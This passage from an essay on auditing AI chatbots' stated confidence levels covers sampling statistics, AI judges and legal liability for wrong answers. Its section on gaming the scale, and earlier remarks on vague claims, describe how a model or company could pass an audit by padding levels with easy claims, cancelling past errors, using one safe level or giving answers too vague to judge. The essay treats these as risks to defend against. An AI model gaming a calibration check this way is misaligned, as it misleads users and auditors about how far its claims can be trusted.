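A confidence level also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes calls for more information about the likelihood and severity of errors in legal AI. A 5 percent chance of naming the wrong film director is harmless, but the same chance of giving the wrong filing deadline could lose someone a case.

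### The audit step by step

An audit of this scale would work as follows:

1. The company publishes the definitions and starts a separate record for each version of the model.
2. Its software logs every claim with its level, subject, date and model version.
3. An outside auditor draws a random sample from each level.
4. Judges who can't see the levels decide whether each claim is right.
5. The auditor compares each level's hit rate, the share of its claims that are right, with the published range.

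The log would contain people's questions about their health and taxes. To protect their privacy, the auditor could write similar questions to test the model, though these may be easier or harder than the real ones.

Suppose the auditor samples 400 claims labeled "very likely", which should be right at least 75 percent of the time, and the judges find that 276 are right. The hit rate $\hat p$ is 69 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a sample of $n$ claims is

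$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.69 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{400}} \approx 0.69 \pm 0.045$$

or about 64.5 to 73.5 percent. The whole interval is below 75, so the level fails.

If the auditor had sampled only 40 claims and found 28 right, the hit rate would be 70 percent and the interval would run from about 56 to 84 percent. The real hit rate could easily be above or below 75 percent, so the auditor could not draw a conclusion either way.

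The usual formula is also unreliable for small samples. If all 40 claims were right, it would give an interval from 100 to 100 percent, as if no error were possible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that these intervals tend to be too narrow. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here would be 91 to 100 percent. For the other two samples it gives 64.3 to 73.3 percent and 54.6 to 81.9 percent, so neither verdict changes.

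A company should pass only if the whole confidence interval for its hit rate is above 75 percent. If inconclusive results also counted as passes, a company could pass by keeping its samples small. If the real hit rate is 80 percent, the auditor needs to check about 500 claims for the company to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

### Claims that nobody can check

A judge can look up a filing deadline but can't find out whether saffron tea would have helped a particular person who never tried it. The auditor can check some claims later. If a chatbot predicts that a bill will pass this year, the auditor can log the prediction and score it in December, much as researchers scored the Canadian intelligence forecasts years later. For other claims, the best test may be whether a panel of specialists agrees. That measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, so the auditor should report those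 claims separately.

Other claims shouldn't get a level. Real World Data Science's *Beyond Quantification* (2025) argues that numbers alone can't capture the ethical and interpretive uncertainty in professional work. An auditor couldn't test whether "You should tell your sister about the diagnosis" is 80 percent likely to be right. A chatbot can instead give the considerations on each side without a percentage.

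An outsider can check a record of factual claims, but not a record of everything a chatbot tells people. The auditor should publish the share of claims at each level that the judges couldn't decide. Otherwise, a model could improve its record by making claims too vague to judge. It could also leave out details, such as by saying a politician was born "in the twentieth century" when the user asked for the year. To discourage this, judges should also mark whether each claim answers the question.

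### Long answers and weak subjects

A long answer may contain ten claims of different quality, and a single confidence level for the whole answer would hide which ones are doubtful. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) have a second model split each answer into claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own. Each claim gets its own confidence score, so a user or a program can accept the high-scoring claims and send the low-scoring ones for checking.

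On trivia questions, this gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for a standard correction applied to whole answers. But AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623, and the Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.208. The comparison is rough because one method scored claims and the other scored answers. An audit that measured only calibration would have missed that the claim scores, though almost perfectly calibrated on average, were worse at showing which claims to doubt.

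Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together. If a model mistakes one politician for another, it may get the birthplace, party and career all wrong. Suppose the 400 claims came from 40 answers with ten claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer was 0.2. By a standard approximation, they would be worth only

$$\frac{400}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.2} \approx 143$$

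independent claims. The interval around 69 percent would widen to about 61 to 77, and the level would no longer clearly fail. The simplest remedy is to sample one claim from each of 400 answers.

A good overall hit rate can hide poor accuracy in one subject. Suppose 300 of the 400 claims are about general knowledge, and 255 of them are right. The other 100 are about tax, and only 45 are right. The overall hit rate is 75 percent, but tax claims labeled "very likely" are wrong more often than right.

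The auditor should therefore test each important subject separately, with a large enough sample for each. The more subjects the auditor tests, the more likely it is that at least one will fail by chance. If the real hit rate in each of 20 subjects is exactly 75 percent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will fail. Before announcing the result, the auditor can guard against this by testing a new sample from any subject that fails.

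### When the judges are wrong or disagree

Specialists can disagree about whether a claim is right, especially in law. Suppose 30 of the 124 claims counted as wrong in the sample of 400 were disputed. Counting them as right would raise the hit rate from 69 to 76.5 percent, so the result would depend on how the disputed claims were judged. The auditor should set a rule for disputes in advance, such as asking a third judge, and publish the hit rate with the disputed claims counted as right and with them counted as wrong.

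Human judges are expensive, so auditors will want to use AI models instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for an AI judge's mistakes. People first check a sample of its decisions to find $q_1$, the share of right answers it accepts, and $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The corrected hit rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

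In one of their examples, a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones. If that judge marked 276 of the 400 claims right, the corrected hit rate would be $0.39/0.60$, or 65 percent.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because people can only estimate the judge's error rates. If they measured those rates on 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from about 54 to 77 percent. The corrected estimate is further below 75 percent, but the interval now includes 75, so the auditor can no longer be sure that the level fails. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the interval narrows to about 57 to 73 percent, and the auditor can again conclude that the level fails. But people would then have to check 2,000 answers, compared with 400 if they did not use the judge.

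An AI judge makes more sense when auditors can reuse one set of human checks across many audits, but the judge's error rates may differ between models and subjects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing these rates, how researchers measured them, and whether they used the same rates for different models.

An AI judge may also share the misconceptions of the model it is judging. Abbasli and colleagues' method did badly on questions built around common misconceptions, with a calibration error of 0.412, because GPT-4o was confident in its wrong claims. Having a model cross-examine the answer for contradictions reduced the error to 0.112. For such questions, an AI judge should have to consult outside sources, and people should check more of its decisions.

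### New versions of the model

A record describes one model and may not apply to its successor. Across the six main models Dai and Wang tested, the gap between the confidence value a model gave most often and its accuracy at that value ranged from 10 to 29 percentage points. If a company replaced one of these models with another and kept the same conversion from confidence values to levels, the labels could immediately be badly wrong.

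The best remedy is to test the new version before release on a bank of questions with known answers. The auditor should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly so that the company can't train the model on them. Asking both versions the same questions also makes a change easier to detect. The company could then adjust the conversion and mark the levels as provisional until the auditor has judged enough claims from real use. Changing the instructions or search tools should also trigger a new test, since either can affect the answers even if the underlying model stays the same.

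### Ways to game the scale

A company could rescue a failing level by adding easy claims to it. Suppose the "very likely" claims have a hit rate of 276 in 400. If the company also labels 96 certain facts "very likely", such as the capital of France, the rate becomes

$$\frac{276 + 96}{400 + 96} = 0.75$$

The original 400 claims are no better than before. A random sample won't solve this, because it will include the easy claims too.

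The Brier score discourages rating obvious facts at too low a level. If each level's midpoint stands for its probability, a claim that is certain to be true receives a penalty of 0.0225 at "very likely" but only about 0.0006 at "almost certain". The auditor could also check some of the claims for obvious facts at the wrong level.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler trick. A forecaster predicts events in groups of three: a coin toss, an event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. The honest forecasts are 50, 0 and 100 percent. Over many tosses, heads will rarely come up exactly half the time, so an honest forecaster will usually show a small calibration error.

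A dishonest forecaster can remove it by giving the impossible event a 50 percent chance after heads and the certain event a 50 percent chance after tails. Every group then adds one hit and one miss to the "50 percent" level, so the record is perfectly calibrated even though one forecast in three is a lie.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose scoring random subsets of the forecasts, so that the forecaster doesn't know which errors to cancel. A chatbot seldom learns which of its past claims were right, but a company that tracked the results and controlled the labels could choose labels that cancel out its earlier errors.

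A model can also pass by giving every claim the same safe level, like the blanket "70 percent" label. If 70 percent of its claims are right, it can label them all "more likely than not." Models already tend to reuse a few values. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its confidence ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68 percent of the questions.

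Some scoring methods reward excessive caution. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) identifies this problem in U-calibration, a measure designed for people who make decisions from forecasts. Scoring random subsets doesn't fix the problem. The auditor should therefore publish the hit rates together with the share of claims at each level and a measure of informativeness such as AUROC. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a calibration measure can make honesty the best strategy when a batch of forecasts is scored together, as in an audit sample.

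An auditor can also test a model with confidence targets, which set how sure it must be before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different targets. An auditor could ask the same 1,000 questions with targets of 50, 75 and 90 percent. As the target rises, the model should decline more questions and get a larger share of its answers right. If it answers the same questions at every target, it is either very sure of them all or ignoring the target, and the auditor can tell which from its accuracy.

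Models may need special training to pass this test. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method failed to make a model behave differently at different confidence targets. The paper proposes a method that teaches the model to decide when to answer, so that no outside program has to convert its confidence into a decision.

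## Who answers for a wrong confidence level

An audit might show that a company's "very likely" claims are right only 69 percent of the time, but the company loses nothing unless someone can make it pay or its customers leave. A lawyer who signs a "should" opinion has more at stake, but with an AI answer, those risks fall on different parties or on nobody.

| What a lawyer can lose | The model | The company that runs it | A professional who uses it |
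|---|---|---|---|
| License | Has none | Generally needs none to offer a chatbot | At risk, as before |
| Money, if careless advice harms a client | Owns nothing | Possible, but its terms of use limit the amount | At risk, as before |
| Reputation | Retraining may change its behavior, but it has no career to protect | At risk, though one wrong answer rarely matters | At risk, as before |

If an accountant uses AI and gives a client a wrong confidence level, the client can still hold the accountant responsible, whereas someone who asks a chatbot directly can hold only the company behind it responsible.

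### Relying on a chatbot's "substantial authority"

Suppose the bakery asks a chatbot about its silo. The chatbot replies that there is substantial authority for the deduction, the bakery claims the deduction without disclosure, and the IRS disallows it. The bakery owes no penalty if the legal sources do amount to substantial authority. Otherwise, it needs the reasonable-cause defense to avoid one.

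In *Huang v. United States* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted a three-part test that courts often apply to taxpayers who relied on an adviser. The adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise, the taxpayer must provide the necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer must actually rely in good faith on the adviser's judgment. A chatbot could make the second and third parts easier to prove than a phone call would, because the log records what the bakery typed and read, but the requirement of a competent professional is the obstacle.

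The IRS's *§ 1.6664–4* (2014) defines advice as a communication of "the analysis or conclusion of a person, other than the taxpayer". A chatbot isn't a person, but the tax code counts companies as persons, so the bakery could argue that the answer was the conclusion of the company running the chatbot. The company's warning that the chatbot's output is no substitute for professional advice would weaken that argument. The argument would be even harder for a corporation defending a tax shelter, because the opinion it relies on must come from a "professional tax advisor".

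The IRS could also use official warnings to argue that the bakery should have known not to trust a chatbot on tax law. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, advises people in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) not to rely solely on AI and reminds them that they are responsible for their returns. The page cites a Washington Post test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers up to half the time on 16 complex questions. That result reveals little about today's models, but the office kept the warning when it updated the page in January 2026.

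Taxpayers have blamed ordinary tax software for years, mostly without success. The Tax Court usually replies with a line from *Bunney*, a 2000 case, that such software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". It repeated the line when it upheld penalties in a case covered by TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense"* (2010), and again in *Bulakites*, described in The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software*. One taxpayer won in 2011, but because the error was an isolated mistake in copying figures from a form, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance*.

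In a more recent case, a car dealership blamed its failure to report large cash payments on a malfunction in its tracking software. The Tax Court rejected this defense, as the Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* recounts. But it also rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that a malfunction can never be reasonable cause, according to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025).

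The reasoning in *Bunney* suits a taxpayer who types in the wrong number, but not a program that receives the right facts and misstates the law, which is the main danger with a chatbot. Jiaxing Huang's case is closer to the chatbot problem. Huang received gifts from her parents abroad in 2015 and 2016, and TurboTax told her that people who receive gifts "don't report anything", but she had to file a form about gifts from abroad. She filed it promptly after learning of the rule in 2018, and the IRS charged her more than \$91,000 in penalties, which it later reduced.

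In May 2025, the judge let her reasonable-cause claim continue. He gave weight to her inexperience, the complexity of the rule, her prompt correction and the advice, which she had saved in a screenshot. But at that stage she only had to show that her claim was plausible. The judge did not find that TurboTax was a competent professional, and her penalty was for a missing form, not for underpaid tax. According to Bloomberg Tax, it is undecided whether, or when, TurboTax's information can count as advice.

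Taxpayers who rely on human advisers have a clearer defense. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) describes a recent case in which the Tax Court found that a couple had reasonable cause to rely on alliantgroup, a large firm that advises on research tax credits. The bakery would probably lose if it relied only on a chatbot's answer, though a sympathetic taxpayer with a good record of the conversation might persuade a court. Its chances should be better if it hired an accountant who used AI without the bakery's knowledge, but Gray Reed points out that a court may still have to decide whether such reliance qualifies.

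The answer could also come from the government's own AI. California's sales-tax agency gave its customer service agents a generative AI tool in August 2025, and *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (Hollingsworth, 2025) reports that experts asked whether taxpayers would face penalties for following the tool's bad advice. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that incorrect answers from the IRS's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. Federal law cancels a penalty caused by erroneous written advice from the IRS, but only if the taxpayer asked for the advice in a specific written request and supplied accurate information. It is unclear whether a question typed to a chatbot would qualify as such a request.

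The Treasury could settle much of this by regulation. *The TurboTax Defense* urged it to publish rules on when an individual can blame software. *Tax Advice and AI*, by Soled and Galler, considers how Congress, the Treasury, the IRS and the courts should respond to taxpayers' reliance on AI.

### Professionals who use AI

Professional rules leave responsibility with the person who signs. On June 24, 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces Circular 230, published an alert on AI in tax practice. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, the alert's overall message is that AI should add to professional judgment without replacing it. Practitioners must check the facts, citations and calculations AI produces, and treat its drafts as a starting point.

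The alert also warns that relying on a system whose workings a practitioner can't inspect "may be unreasonable under section 10.37", the rule on written advice, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*. A printed confidence level wouldn't solve this. Even if an audit had shown that a chatbot's "very likely" claims were right 85 percent of the time, the practitioner would still have to relate the law to the client's facts.

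A good record could, however, reduce the checking required. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that the necessary amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read them all after testing the tool's accuracy on a smaller sample. A published hit rate for each confidence level could serve a similar purpose, provided that the questions used to calculate it resembled the lawyer's own.

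The tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva would be stricter. In Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans—Pt. 2* (2026), Siva argues that AI is a tool, not a supervised assistant, and that the Treasury should treat using its legal content without human checking as a breach of Circular 230. Siva observes that a broken calculator displays "ERROR", while a failing AI produces a plausible falsehood. An informative confidence level would provide part of the warning that the AI fails to give.

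Courts already punish careless use of AI. In February 2026, a federal appeals court sanctioned a lawyer who had used AI to write much of a brief, hadn't checked it, and then answered the court's questions evasively. The court saw no need for a special AI rule because existing rules require accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans—Pt. 1* (2026) reports that the Tax Court had earlier struck out a memorandum that relied on fabricated cases.

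These failures can affect clients. In a British tax appeal described in Ross Martin's *Accountants misuse of AI in FTT case*, the taxpayer, Mr. Elden, told the tribunal that he had relied fully on his accountants for a written argument that contained inaccurate case summaries. The accountants did not admit to using AI until after the tribunal had circulated its draft judgment.

All these cases involve invented or misdescribed sources, which an opponent can detect by checking the citations. If a lawyer instead copied a chatbot's "should" when the authorities support only "more likely than not", every citation could be real. It would be much harder to prove that the lawyer had been careless, because specialists disagree widely about "should".

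### When a company must stand behind its chatbot

The best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travelers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and argued that Moffatt should have checked the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt C\$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

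The Air Canada ruling doesn't establish that AI developers are liable for everything their models write. It is a small-claims ruling, which doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned an airline answering its own customer about its own prices. A developer whose chatbot answers a stranger's question about saffron tea has a weaker connection to both the person and the subject.

Courts have reached different results when a chatbot makes false claims about third parties. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Four months earlier, a Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and on the fact that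 the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Both cases concerned reputations, so they are only an indirect guide to liability for bad advice, but the Georgia ruling gives companies a reason to print warnings.

The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker will not be able to avoid liability through its terms of use.

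The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a bakery that paid a tax penalty. Someone who stopped taking an antidepressant because a chatbot was "almost certain" about saffron tea, and became seriously ill, might have a claim. The company could respond that the chatbot's answer was mere information, which the directive excludes. The injured person would reply that the software was defective because it produced unsafe answers. Courts will have to decide between these arguments. They must consider how the maker presented a product when judging whether it is defective, and a printed confidence level would be part of that presentation.

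### Careful levels or blanket hedging

SEC staff won't accept a tax opinion filed for a public offering if its writer tells investors that they can't rely on it. AI companies routinely use similar disclaimers. In its December 2024 terms for individual users, OpenAI warned people not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. It also limited its liability to the greater of \$100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. The SEC can enforce its position because companies need its clearance before they sell shares under a registration statement, but nobody reviews a chatbot's answers before users read them.

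A company that printed "at least 95% certain" beside a claim while telling users not to rely on it would be seeking their trust without accepting liability. If courts enforced the disclaimer, the company would pay nothing when the level was wrong, but if they held the company to the level, it might stop printing it.

One prediction is that liability would make developers state levels carefully. The other is that they would hedge everything. Both can be right, depending on the amounts involved. Let $v$ be the extra value to the company of a firm answer compared with a hedged one, because users prefer firm answers. Let $d$ be the average cost in legal claims when a firm answer is wrong, and $p$ the chance that the answer is right. If hedged answers carry no liability, a firm answer pays only when

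$$v > (1-p)\,d \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{v}{d}$$

Suppose a firm answer is worth one cent more than a hedged one. If a wrong firm answer costs the company 4 cents on average, it should give firm answers only when it is more than 75 percent confident. If a wrong firm answer costs \$1, the company should hedge everything below 99 percent, and most useful distinctions disappear. If disclaimers reduce the cost below one cent, the company should answer everything firmly, including guesses.

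Tax practitioners once put disclaimers on nearly every email, which supports the fear of blanket hedging. But one standard paragraph was enough to free them from duties the Treasury had imposed. Companies would have less reason to rely on standard disclaimers under a rule that ignored them and penalized a confidence level only when the record showed it was wrong.

### Substitutes for liability

Developers can already penalize a model in training for stating the wrong level. This changes the model's behavior directly, which a lawsuit can't do, but it doesn't compensate anyone who acted on a wrong answer. The developer also decides how large the penalties are.

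Published audit results would put the company's reputation at risk. Most individual users would probably never read them, but a hospital or law firm choosing between two systems has more reason to, and it could also ask for a contractual warranty.

Suppose a company promises a law firm that at least 75 percent of its "very likely" claims will be right, and agrees to refund part of the fee if fewer than 300 of 400 sampled claims are. If the true rate is 80 percent, the chance of a refund is less than 1 percent. If it is 70 percent, the chance is about 98 percent. The company therefore pays for miscalibration rather than for every mistake, so it has less reason to hedge than if it were liable for each wrong answer.

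A warranty like this has two gaps. A company can meet it by giving well-supported claims a low confidence label, so the contract would also need to reward informative labels. And if answers are right exactly as often as promised, a client harmed by a wrong one receives nothing under the warranty, though the law firm would still be responsible to that client for its own carelessness.

Insurance could cover some of those individual losses. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, began offering cover for AI failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London. But in late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

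An insurer would need the same record that an auditor would. Suppose a policy covers 10,000 claims labeled "at least 95%" and pays \$200 for each one that is wrong. The insurer should expect to pay \$60,000 if 97 percent of the claims are right, but \$200,000 if only 90 percent are. An insurer that set its price by the label alone could lose heavily, so it would have good reason to pay for an independent audit before selling the policy.
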